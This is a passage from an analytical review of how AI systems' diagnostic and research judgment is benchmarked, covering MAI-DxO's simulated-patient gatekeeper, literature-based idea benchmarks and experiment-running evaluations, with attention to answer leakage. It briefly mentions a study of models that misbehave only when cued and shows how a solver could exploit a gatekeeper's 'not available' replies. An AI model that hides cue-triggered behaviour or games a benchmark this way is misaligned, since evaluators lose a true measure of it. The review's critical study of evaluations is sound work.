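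With this design, a solver can take a different route from the original doctors and still get full credit. It also tests whether the solver knows what to look for. Most medical AI systems instead examine all the symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a test for toxic alcohols, and spent $795. The gatekeeper disclosed the hand sanitizer as soon as MAI-DxO asked, which a real patient might not have done.

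### Why "not available" gives the path away

In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the case file didn't contain what the solver requested. This happened with a significant fraction of requests from both physicians and models. Nori and colleagues found that solvers could tell from this reply that they had left the original doctors' path, which discouraged them from pursuing reasonable alternatives.

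Some made-up numbers show how much such a reply can reveal. Say that a case report includes the confirming test for the true disease 95% of the time, because the doctors could hardly have made the diagnosis without it. It includes the confirming test for a given wrong disease only 30% of the time, because the doctors pursued only some of the alternatives. A solver who thinks a disease is 50% likely orders its confirming test and hears that the result isn't available. The probability of that disease falls to

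(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 7%

The solver has almost ruled out the disease without learning anything about the patient. A solver could order confirming tests one after another until the gatekeeper had a result to report.

Nori and colleagues therefore changed the gatekeeper to generate a synthetic finding that fits the rest of the case, without labeling it as synthetic.

### What an invented result can get wrong

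Nori and colleagues describe the invented finding as what the test would likely have shown, but real tests don't always give the likely result. For example, a test might detect a disease in 80% of patients who have it and give a false alarm in 10% of those who don't. If the disease was 30% likely beforehand, a real positive result raises that to 77%. A gatekeeper that has the diagnosis and always reports the most likely result would give every patient with the disease a positive and everyone else a negative. This would make a mediocre test perfect, so a solver who ordered it could stop sooner and spend less.

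This could matter more for puzzling cases than for ordinary ones. Some cases are presumably hard because a test misled the doctors or the disease looked unusual, and a typical invented result would make those cases easier.

The gatekeeper can also make a case harder. The original doctors may have found a tumour with a biopsy when an unusual blood test would also have revealed it. If nobody ran that blood test, the gatekeeper might invent a normal result and steer the solver away from the right answer. This would bring back the bias towards the tests the original doctors chose, and the solver would have no way to tell that the result was wrong.

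A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, for clues to the diagnosis, results that nobody had ordered and other faults. They flagged eight, and after discussion concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence against obvious hints, but it is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 0.6% per reply. The physicians who took the test made about 14 requests per case, so a leak rate of 0.6% would affect about 8% of cases.

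The review can't establish whether the invented results were accurate, because there were no real results to compare them with. A result that is too typical also looks appropriate to a reviewer. One way to measure accuracy would be to delete a real result from a case file, have the gatekeeper invent a replacement and compare the two. Over many cases, this would show how often the invented results are wrong and whether they favor the known diagnosis. However, it would cover only tests that doctors chose to order, and the results of other tests may be easier or harder to guess.

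### What the 2025 preprint found

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests to tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
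|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The figures for AI systems cover all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so using the full set doesn't make them look better against the physicians.

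Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from o3. Without a budget limit, the panel raised accuracy by only three points over o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost by 40%. The panel helped weaker models more.

The cost measure charges $300 for each visit to a physician, and consecutive questions count as one visit. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. Charging for tests discourages a solver from ordering everything, but the prices leave out pain, risk to the patient and the time spent waiting for results.

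Nori and colleagues kept the 56 recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the development team until the methods were final. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the other 248, which suggests that neither memorisation nor overfitting explains its score. In one caption, they describe the hidden cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the text they claim only that most appeared after the models' training cutoffs. A model with a training cutoff in 2026 could have been trained on all 304 cases, so the same comparison could not rule out memorisation for that model.

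The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They completed an average of 36 cases each, at about 12 minutes per case. The best physician got 41% right. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because a search might have turned up the published case. This was a sensible precaution, but doctors normally look things up when a case baffles them.

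### The 2026 study in *Science*

The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addresses this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 journal cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. Reference materials therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between unaided physicians and MAI-DxO. The 83% score has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

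The study also includes a separate set of more typical emergency department cases. MAI-DxO got 80% of these right, and physicians 47%.

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer would usually refer the patient to an oncologist, who would choose the later tests. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be the fairer comparison. The 47-point lead on the journal cases therefore reflects the breadth of the system's medical knowledge as well as its skill in choosing tests.

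### How firm the published diagnosis is

A diagnosis based on something like a tissue sample or a bacterial culture is a more reliable answer key than a panel's opinion. But one diagnosis can contain several claims, some more certain than others. In one of the benchmark's cases, a biologically active teratoma, a kind of tumour, caused a newborn's low blood sugar. A pathologist can identify the tumour under a microscope, but has to infer that it caused the low blood sugar. The judge's scoring guide covers both the disease and its cause, and a major error about the cause makes an answer wrong.

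Even so, mistakes in the answer key can't explain much of the difference between MAI-DxO and the physicians. If 5% of the published diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would still score about 95%.

The answer key is probably less reliable for cases from outside the journal. *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a second clinical set taken from hospital records and closer in form to discharge summaries. A discharge diagnosis may be only the treating doctors' best explanation when the patient went home. Whoever wrote the summary also knew that explanation and may have left out findings that didn't fit it. A score on these cases therefore partly measures agreement with the treating doctors.

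The judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. To check the judge, Microsoft's physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate AI system and 56 from the human participants. The judge's agreement with the physicians, corrected for chance, was 0.70 out of 1 for the AI diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. They disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and the physicians thought the judge had been too strict on four of them. Grading errors this rare can't explain the gap either.

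### Selecting unusual cases that somebody solved

The journal picks difficult cases that make good teaching material. The 304 cases include no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so they can't be used to measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

This selection can change which solver looks better. For example, a set of symptoms might indicate a common illness in 95% of a clinic's patients and a rare one in 5%, while in published cases the common illness makes up 20% and the rare one 80%. Without ordering any tests, a doctor who always names the common illness would be right about 95% of the clinic's patients but only 20% of the published cases. A system that always names the rare illness, also without ordering tests, would score 80% on the published cases but be right about only 5% of the clinic's patients.

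The example is exaggerated, because real solvers order tests. But Microsoft's team could adjust MAI-DxO using the 248 older cases, while nobody told the physicians whether their diagnoses were right, so only MAI-DxO could adapt to the unusual mix. The emergency cases are better evidence. MAI-DxO led by 33 points there, which is less than its 47-point lead on the journal cases but still large, so a habit of suspecting rare diseases is unlikely to be the main reason it did better.

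Every journal case also has an answer, so the only risk of continuing to look is a higher testing bill. In practice, a doctor sometimes has to accept that more tests won't help. Research investigations often end without an answer, so a benchmark built only from solved ones would not test whether a model gives up when it should.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study would replace the simulated patients with real ones, but if MAI-DxO requests a test that the physicians would not order, the hospital will have to run it or leave the result blank.

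### What a research simulator would have to know

Much of this design would work for debugging. In the case of the crashing training jobs, a model would start with a one-sentence report of the crashes and could request any further information. The evaluator would charge it for compute and engineers' time, then check whether it named the debugging flag. A model that reverted the upgrade piece by piece could get full credit, even though the engineer never tried that.

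The gatekeeper could work out many of the missing results from the known cause. If the flag caused the crashes, removing the part of the upgrade that set it should stop them. That prediction could be wrong if the upgrade contained a second fault that nobody noticed.

Open-ended research is much harder to simulate. A language model can invent a believable blood count for a patient with leukaemia because doctors have recorded so many real ones, but a new experiment has no such record. By the standard in *rTaste*, a pilot experiment is worth running only when its result is uncertain, and those are the results a simulator would predict least reliably.

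When the simulator has to guess a result, the score partly measures whether the tested model's predictions match the simulator's. Both might wrongly predict, for example, that more training data would fix a certain weakness. The tested model would propose collecting more data, the simulator would report an improvement, and the proposal would look like good judgment. A simulator from another company would help only if it didn't make the same mistake.

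An evaluator could limit the damage by scoring only attempts in which the known facts determine every invented result that mattered. The gatekeeper would still answer every request, so the model would get no clue about which path the researchers took. But this scoring rule would tend to exclude the most original attempts, because those depend most on experiments nobody has run.

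## Published papers as the answer key

A simulator has to guess the results of experiments that the original researchers never ran, but other teams sometimes run those experiments later and publish the results. Several recent tests take advantage of this by hiding part of the published literature from a model, having it propose research, and scoring its proposals against the hidden part. (Tests that have a model predict an experiment's hidden result are different, because running the experiment can settle them.) Scoring proposals against published work requires neither invented results nor an expert panel, and it can draw on many thousands of papers. But the scores then depend on what other people chose to study, managed to finish and got published, which only partly reflects good judgment.

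### Hiding part of a single paper

The simplest version uses one paper at a time. Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierScience Bench*, removed the methods sections from 88 AI papers and had language models predict the missing methods. Several models graded the predictions by majority vote. Even the strongest models tested struggled.

A 2026 experiment with AI safety papers suggests that scores based on published papers depend heavily on which paper is used. The experimenters took four papers, left only the headline finding of each visible, and had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments each. A model judge credited a proposal if it made the same change as a hidden experiment, whatever result it predicted. For one paper, the seven models together got credit for all eight hidden findings.

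For another paper, about AI models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues, the models found two of seven. The other five involved inoculation prompting, a training technique that pairs bad examples with an instruction requesting bad behaviour, which no model thought of. The models' own proposals still looked sensible, such as testing whether an investigator could discover the cue without seeing the training data. The low score may therefore reflect an unusual choice in the paper more than poor judgment by the models.

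Comparing a proposal with a whole field's later papers reduces this problem, because the model gets credit if anybody took up its idea.

### HindSight

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) scores research ideas by whether later papers resemble them and how successful those papers were. Jiang set a cutoff of June 2023 and collected 27,589 AI papers on ten topics published over the next 30 months. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas. For half of them, it started from an existing paper and could retrieve others from before the cutoff, while for the rest it got only a topic name and a general instruction.

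A program called SPECTER2 converts each idea, and each later paper's title and abstract, into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A paper matches an idea if it is among the 20 closest and its similarity is at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each paper *p* also has an impact score

*h(p)* = 0.6 · *c(p)* + 0.4 · *v(p)*

Here *c(p)* is the paper's citation count, scaled from 0 for the least cited paper to 1 for the most cited, and *v(p)* is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest *h* among its matches, or zero if it has none. Jiang also had another model, Qwen3-32B, rate every idea from 1 to 10.

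| | Ideas written with retrieval | Ideas written from the topic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Model judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Model judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Model judge's rating of expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |

The ideas written with retrieval scored 2.5 times as high on average as the other group's, but the model judge's overall ratings showed no significant difference between the two groups. Most of the gap in scores arose because the retrieval ideas were 1.9 times as likely to match anything at all. Among ideas with a match, they scored only 1.3 times as high.

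Citations seem to have had little influence on HindSight's scores. The median score of 0.403 is almost certainly 0.4 for a leading conference plus 0.003 for citations, because a few heavily cited papers stretch the citation scale so far that most others score near zero on it. HindSight is therefore closer to a test of whether similar work appeared at a leading conference than a test of impact.

Small changes in the threshold also change the size of the gap, because nearly all the similarities lay between 0.91 and 0.98. At 0.93 almost every idea had a match, and the retrieval ideas scored only 1.1 times as high. At 0.965 they scored 3.8 times as high. Jiang chose 0.96 because it separated the two groups strongly and still left enough matches to analyse. Retrieval came out ahead at every threshold tested, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the figure of 2.5 is not secure.

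It is also unclear how much of the advantage is foresight. Jiang notes that SPECTER2 mainly detects topic similarity. A model that has just read real papers will tend to use their vocabulary and choose narrower topics, which could produce more matches even if its ideas are no better.

Among the retrieval ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other ideas the correlation was −0.14, which could be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI agents, which matched no paper and which Jiang considers too broad to publish. But a perfect judge of novelty might produce the same correlation, because most papers extend existing work and a truly original idea will resemble fewer of them.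 To distinguish the two explanations, somebody would have to find out whether the novel ideas without a match were any good.

### Good ideas that nobody pursued

An excellent idea that nobody takes up within 30 months scores zero on HindSight, the same as a worthless one. Jiang calls this conformity bias and considers it an acceptable tradeoff for measuring whether a model anticipates real trends.

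The bias can be large. In a field of 300 independent teams, if each has a 1% chance of thinking of an idea and publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If each team's chance is 0.1%, it falls to 26%. The score therefore favours ideas that many people would have had. A laboratory choosing its next project has reason to prefer ideas that few others would have, because repeating what a dozen other teams are about to publish adds little.

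Teams also seldom publish failed experiments, so a direction that many tried and abandoned can look the same in the literature as one that nobody considered.

Zhong and colleagues address part of this problem in IdeaTaste by measuring how closely human papers match one another. Their program breaks each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and gives more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. By this measure, the 2026 papers matched 11% to 14% of one another's content, depending on the field. The models' proposals reached 18% of that human level on average. The human level is a more sensible target than a perfect match, though it still treats being typical as the goal.

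They also had 11 reviewers score 192 documents from 0 to 100, without telling them which were AI proposals and which were 2026 papers:

| | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a 2026 paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals with no match | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| 2026 papers that matched an AI proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| 2026 papers with no match | 49.0 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is thin. The two groups of AI proposals have almost the same overall rating, and with 48 documents in each group, the 8-point difference in expected success could be due to chance. The blinding was also imperfect, since in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals, the reviewer identified the proposal as AI-written. Still, the unmatched proposals as a group didn't look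 like neglected good ideas.

The table gives little support for measuring quality by matches. Papers that no model anticipated were rated about as highly as papers that a model did anticipate. The comparison between models is stronger evidence against the measure. Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5, while the other five models averaged between 36 and 47.

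### What other tests count as success

Several other tests use later events, rather than a matching paper, as the answer key. Tian and colleagues built ForeSci's 500 tasks around developments in four areas of AI after a cutoff date. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) looks for later papers that take up a model's questions about the atmospheres of distant planets. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes such as citations and conference awards. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the standing of the journal that published a paper. A smaller test ranks papers by citation velocity, the number of citations they gain per month.

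| Test | Later event that counts as correct | What else influences that event |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight | A similar paper, with extra credit for citations and a leading conference | Fashion, reviewers' preferences, the authors' fame |
| IdeaTaste | Papers from 2026 that cite the same work or share the idea | Fashion, and which experiments researchers could afford |
| ForeSci | Which directions grew, which bottlenecks mattered and which conferences suited a project | Funding, fashion, the customs of each conference |
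| Astronomy backtest | Papers that answer a question or make progress on it | Telescope schedules, the popularity of particular planets |
| Proof of Time | Citations, awards, researchers' next topics and benchmark scores | Prestige, committee preferences, company spending |
| Citation velocity | Citations per month over the first 15 months | Visibility, the authors' networks, how easily others can reuse the method |
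| Journal tier | Publication in a journal of one of four ranks | Editors' preferences, dominant theories, caution about unusual work |

The astronomy test shows that later researchers' engagement with a question can be weak evidence of its value. Mao gave each system only literature from before 2021, then had a model judge compare its questions with papers from 2021 to 2026. In the larger of two runs, one baseline picked past papers at random and inserted their main findings into a template question. Later papers engaged with 73% of these questions and answered 11%. They engaged with 96% of the questions from a language model that was simply asked for important ones, but answered only 15%.

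The timing of papers also depended on equipment. One question was about detecting carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1 with the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody could study it before the telescope launched, and the first relevant paper appeared in 2024. If the window had closed in 2023, the question would have counted as ignored.

Mao also counts a question as a success when later work overturns the claim behind it. One system questioned a published finding of unusually little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b. Three later analyses, using different methods or data, found that the low figure was an artifact. This is better evidence of judgment than a similar paper would be, because the system picked out a published result that turned out to be wrong. Such cases are rare. Later work overturned the claim behind none of the 125 questions from the directly prompted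 model. For systems that first looked for tensions and weak points in the old evidence, later papers answered 39% of the questions, and 13% of the questions led to an overturned claim.

Citation counts are hard to interpret. In the velocity test, models read a short description of the main idea of each of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. This may be weak evidence about their judgment, because leaving out papers with few citations removes the easiest comparisons, and a short description omits much of what made a paper useful.

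Ye and colleagues compare only papers from the same conference and year, so none has had much longer than the others to collect citations. But the models' input also includes the authors' names, so a model can score points by recognising famous researchers.

Journal rank has the advantage that editors and reviewers decide whether to accept a paper before anyone knows how often it will be cited. Gong, Li and Zhou reduced social science articles to short pitches, without methods or results, and trained small models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each one. On management articles, their best model got 59.2% right. Journal editors and editorial board members, judging by majority vote, got 41.6% right on the articles where the vote produced a winner. Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%, and random guessing would get 25%.

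This doesn't show that the small model has better judgment than the editors. Journals also accept papers for their methods and results, which the pitches leave out. Training on thousands of labelled pitches could teach a model which topics and phrases are common in each tier, an advantage the editors and the general models lacked.

A second experiment supports this reading. When the models only had to choose between two pitches, GPT-5.2 got 78.7% right and a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 got 84.3%, against 50% for guessing. The general models often identified the paper from the better journal but could not locate the boundaries between the tiers. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that models trained this way may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant theories.

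The key can also penalise a reasonable disagreement. In one ForeSci task, a model ranked work on evaluating embodied AI (robots and similar systems) last because the tools were immature. The answer key ranked it first, on the grounds that the immature tools were the most urgent bottleneck. Tian and colleagues cite this as an example of a persuasive answer that fails to anticipate the field's direction. But waiting for better tools can be a sound plan for one team even if the field needs someone to build them.

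### Leakage through training data

Cutting off the reading list doesn't help if the model has already read the later papers in training.

HindSight has this problem for part of its period. Jiang states that the model's training cutoff should fall some months after the test's cutoff date to prevent leakage, but it should fall before. The test's cutoff is June 2023 and Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so the model may have seen six months of the papers used to score it. Jiang's leading example of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage alone doesn't explain the gap between them, but a starting paper on the right subject could have helped Llama recall later papers.

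Zhong and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing two models trained before 2026 with four released between July and September 2026. If exposure to the 2026 papers helped, the newer models should have matched more of them. Instead, the two older models reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached about 14%.

This is some evidence against a large leak, but six models are too few to isolate its effect. The older pair's lead comes mostly from Llama 4 Scout. When models could read one another's proposals, Scout averaged about 34% of the human level across the four fields, compared with about 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other older model, and about 21% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones. A leak could have raised the newer models' scores while some other difference, such as more specific proposals, lowered them by more.

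Similar wording is also ambiguous evidence of leakage. In Mao's test, the directly prompted model's questions resembled later papers more closely than any other system's did, which at first suggested that those papers were in its training data. Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, and the last period began after the model's training ended. The model's wording was still the closest, possibly because it writes in the style of a scientific abstract.

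Asking models whether they recognise a paper is also an unreliable way to tell whether they saw it in training. In the experiment with safety papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 claimed to recognise a paper that came out after their training data ended, and to recall its hidden findings. The experimenters then had models guess the authors' surnames, and several got one right by guessing common surnames, "Li" or "Wang". A fairer check would compare what a model can recall with what an older model can guess from the title alone.

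Tian and colleagues used only models with stated training cutoffs before ForeSci's earliest cutoff date, September 30, 2025. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that appeared only in later papers. None of the 117 suspicious mentions turned out to be a leak. This search would catch an answer that names a later method, but not one that uses leaked knowledge of which direction became popular and describes it in general terms.

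BioStudyBench cites research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. Jhang's hindsight experiment had more encouraging results, but it stated the outcome in a sentence of the prompt, which a model can identify and set aside. A model can't isolate knowledge from its training in the same way. If it learned in 2024 that a method succeeded, it may be more likely to suggest that method without being able to trace the preference to a particular paper.

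The most reliable remedy is to collect the proposals before the answers exist. Mao has frozen 200 questions from four systems, dated August 17, 2026, and will score them against papers from 2027 to 2030. No model could have had access to those papers, but the systems will be several years old by the time the results are in.

### Leakage through search

The developers of the AIA Forecaster, an AI system that predicts events with the help of web search, estimated that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. That sounds small, but a forecast may use many results. If a model reads 50 and the leaks are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is

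1 − (1 − 0.0165)⁵⁰ ≈ 56%

Leaks probably cluster around particular questions, which would make the share of affected forecasts smaller. A low rate of leaks per search result is still compatible with the pervasive leakage found in the audit of Google's date filter.

ForeSci and Proof of Time avoid the problem by disconnecting models from the internet and supplying a fixed set of documents, though the documents also need checking for later information. One of Mao's baselines turned the most-cited papers from before 2021 into questions, using citation counts from 2026. Those counts include five years of later citations, so the baseline had indirect information about which papers would matter. Later papers answered 26% of its questions, the highest rate among the four simple baselines in the larger run.

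### How scores move when the judge changes

Somebody also has to decide whether a later paper really carries out a proposal. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested how much this matters. They gave models the recent literature on 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, which makes 624 cases, and requested five ideas for each. A model judge then compared the ideas with papers from roughly the next four months, scoring how closely they agreed on the problem, the method and the specifics. Two judges graded the same ideas, and the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the five ideas found a match:

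| Forecaster | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Qwen3.5-9B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, using a summary of recent papers | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1, using a summary | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, using a summary | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, using selected past papers | 45.4% | 27.7% |
| A specially trained forecaster | 54.5% | 29.6% |

The trained forecaster's score in the last row differs by 25 points between the two judges, which puts it just above Qwen3.5-9B with a summary under one and far below it under the other. Part of the drop is due to a technical fault. As a judge, Qwen3.5-9B returned no usable grades in 72 of the trained forecaster's 624 cases, though counting all 72 as matches would raise the score only to about 41%. Failures in other cases may account for more of the gap, and Li and colleagues treat all of this judge's scores as provisional. The three models that used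 summaries ranked in the same order under both judges.

Both judges may also favor vague ideas. GPT-4.1-mini rated a sample of the ideas for breadth from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers. Ideas that GPT-4.1 wrote from summaries averaged 3.6, and those from Qwen2.5-14B averaged 6.5. The broadest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%, so breadth could explain part of Qwen2.5's lead. Stricter matching left most of that lead intact, but Li and colleagues point out that a broad idea can still closely fit a particular paper.

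Human judgments aren't a firm standard for these decisions either. In an earlier study by the same group, eight annotators judged whether papers matched ideas, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.135 out of 1. Mao had two people label the outcomes of research questions and found agreement of 0.17, while leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60. As with expert panels, the models' higher agreement may only reflect shared habits. Mao's comparisons between systems still held under three different judges, which makes them more trustworthy than any single percentage.

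## Running the work afresh

When a proposal matches no later paper, someone has to run the experiment to find out whether the idea is any good. Several recent evaluations therefore score models against experimental results, most of them using new experiments.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that expense by using comparisons that researchers had already run. When researchers publish a new AI method, they usually test it and several rival methods on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues gave models descriptions of two such methods, without the results, and asked which had done better on more of the benchmarks. One pair might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after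 June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model.

GPT-4.1 got about 52% right without special training, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues then trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for retrieving older papers, and its accuracy rose to 77%.

The 52% is well above chance. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, a model had to pick the right idea in both orders, so random answers would score 25%. A model that changed its answer with the order on a fifth of the pairs and got 65% of the rest right would score 52%. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from more consistent answers instead of better predictions.

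For a human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs from language processing, with five researchers on each topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 29 (64.4%) |

The middle row overstates how well the researchers did, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones using the same 45 answers. Each score also has a margin of error of about 14 points, so even the gap between the first and last rows could be due to chance. The comparison better supports a more modest conclusion, that experts find these predictions very hard.

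Both outcomes are known for every pair, but only because somebody chose to test the two ideas and published the comparison. Researchers also have reason to tune their own method carefully, and to drop it if it keeps losing. A laboratory deciding what to try next is choosing among ideas that haven't been filtered in this way.

Wen and colleagues therefore ran a second check on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. About half came from an AI agent and half from researchers, and an earlier study had paid experts to carry them all out. Dropping ties left 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing baseline, and the trained system got 21 of them right (63.6%).

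This is the more relevant test, but it is too small to settle much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If 21 of the 33 new ideas beat their baselines, someone who always backed the new idea would also have scored 63.6%. Cutting the margin of error to five points would take about 350 ideas, or some 36,000 hours of expert work at the average of 103.4 hours per idea.

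### Running every proposal

Small experiments are much cheaper now that AI agents can carry them out. In *rTaste*, six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. One run failed because the model's provider refused the requests, which left 415 experiments.

Before anything ran, the model had to set a threshold for each of its five experiments, such as a difference of more than five percentage points between two methods. It gave the probability that each result would pass its threshold, then ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. A separate model wrote the code and attempted all five, regardless of rank. The test harness then deleted the results and reran the code on a fresh machine. In total, 412 experiments produced a result, so the outcome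 is known for almost every option.

*rTaste* grades the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A lower score is better, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The pass rate from the other papers, used for every experiment | 0.240 |
| The model that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
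| Average of six models that read only the paper and the proposals | 0.179 |

The proposing models clearly had some ability to predict how their experiments would turn out. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, was about as accurate. The hours the proposer spent searching the literature and reading code made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

Passing a threshold is also a poor measure of an experiment's worth, because the model chooses the threshold. Four of the runs on one paper tested nearly the same hypothesis. Three required a difference of 5 points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than the two Claude models, and passed half as often.

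The rankings were less impressive than the forecasts. Three model auditors rated the finished experiments, and the proposer's top-ranked experiment was the one they valued most in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment that the model wrote down first worked about as well, trailing the top-ranked one by 3 points (95% range −8 to 15). Models tended to write down obvious follow-ups first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them.

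Even the 38% may be too generous, because the auditors had seen the results, like the doctors who reviewed cases with known outcomes. They ranked sound experiments higher when the result had passed the threshold. Much of this preference is legitimate, since those experiments usually gave clearer evidence. However, the proposers' first choices also passed more often than their last choices (47% against 29%). A model could therefore do well on the ranking by picking the experiments most likely to pass, even if a less certain one would have taught researchers more. A second set of auditors who read only the plans would help distinguish the ability to predict which experiments will pass from the ability to choose informative ones. This would take little extra work because the plans are already written.

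*rTaste* has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether researchers would choose correctly more than 38% of the time. Two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. In a small check with faults planted in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight of the faults and raised no false alarms on the originals. This suggests that they can spot broken experiments, but it doesn't show whether they can recognise important ones.

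### A human baseline for new experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with people. In TasteVal, the model or person being tested receives a fixed problem and describes experiments to a coding agent, which runs them and reports back. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a better programmer has no advantage. The final score depends on how well the resulting solution works, so any approach can earn full credit.

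Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The experts had 4 to 16 hours beforehand to read about the subject. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached equal scores with less than half the computation.

TasteVal provides the clearest evidence so far of a model choosing experiments better than experts, because the grader compared the results of the model's experiments with those of the experts'. But TasteVal supplies the problem and, in most runs, a quick and reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the measure, so 0.54 understates how well the model would do on equal terms.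 With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

New results also vary from run to run. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to see how much their scores changed. They estimate that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would have at least a third as much error as someone who assumed the previous score would repeat. An evaluator who runs each option only once will sometimes rate the worse one higher.

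### Research questions with unpublished answers

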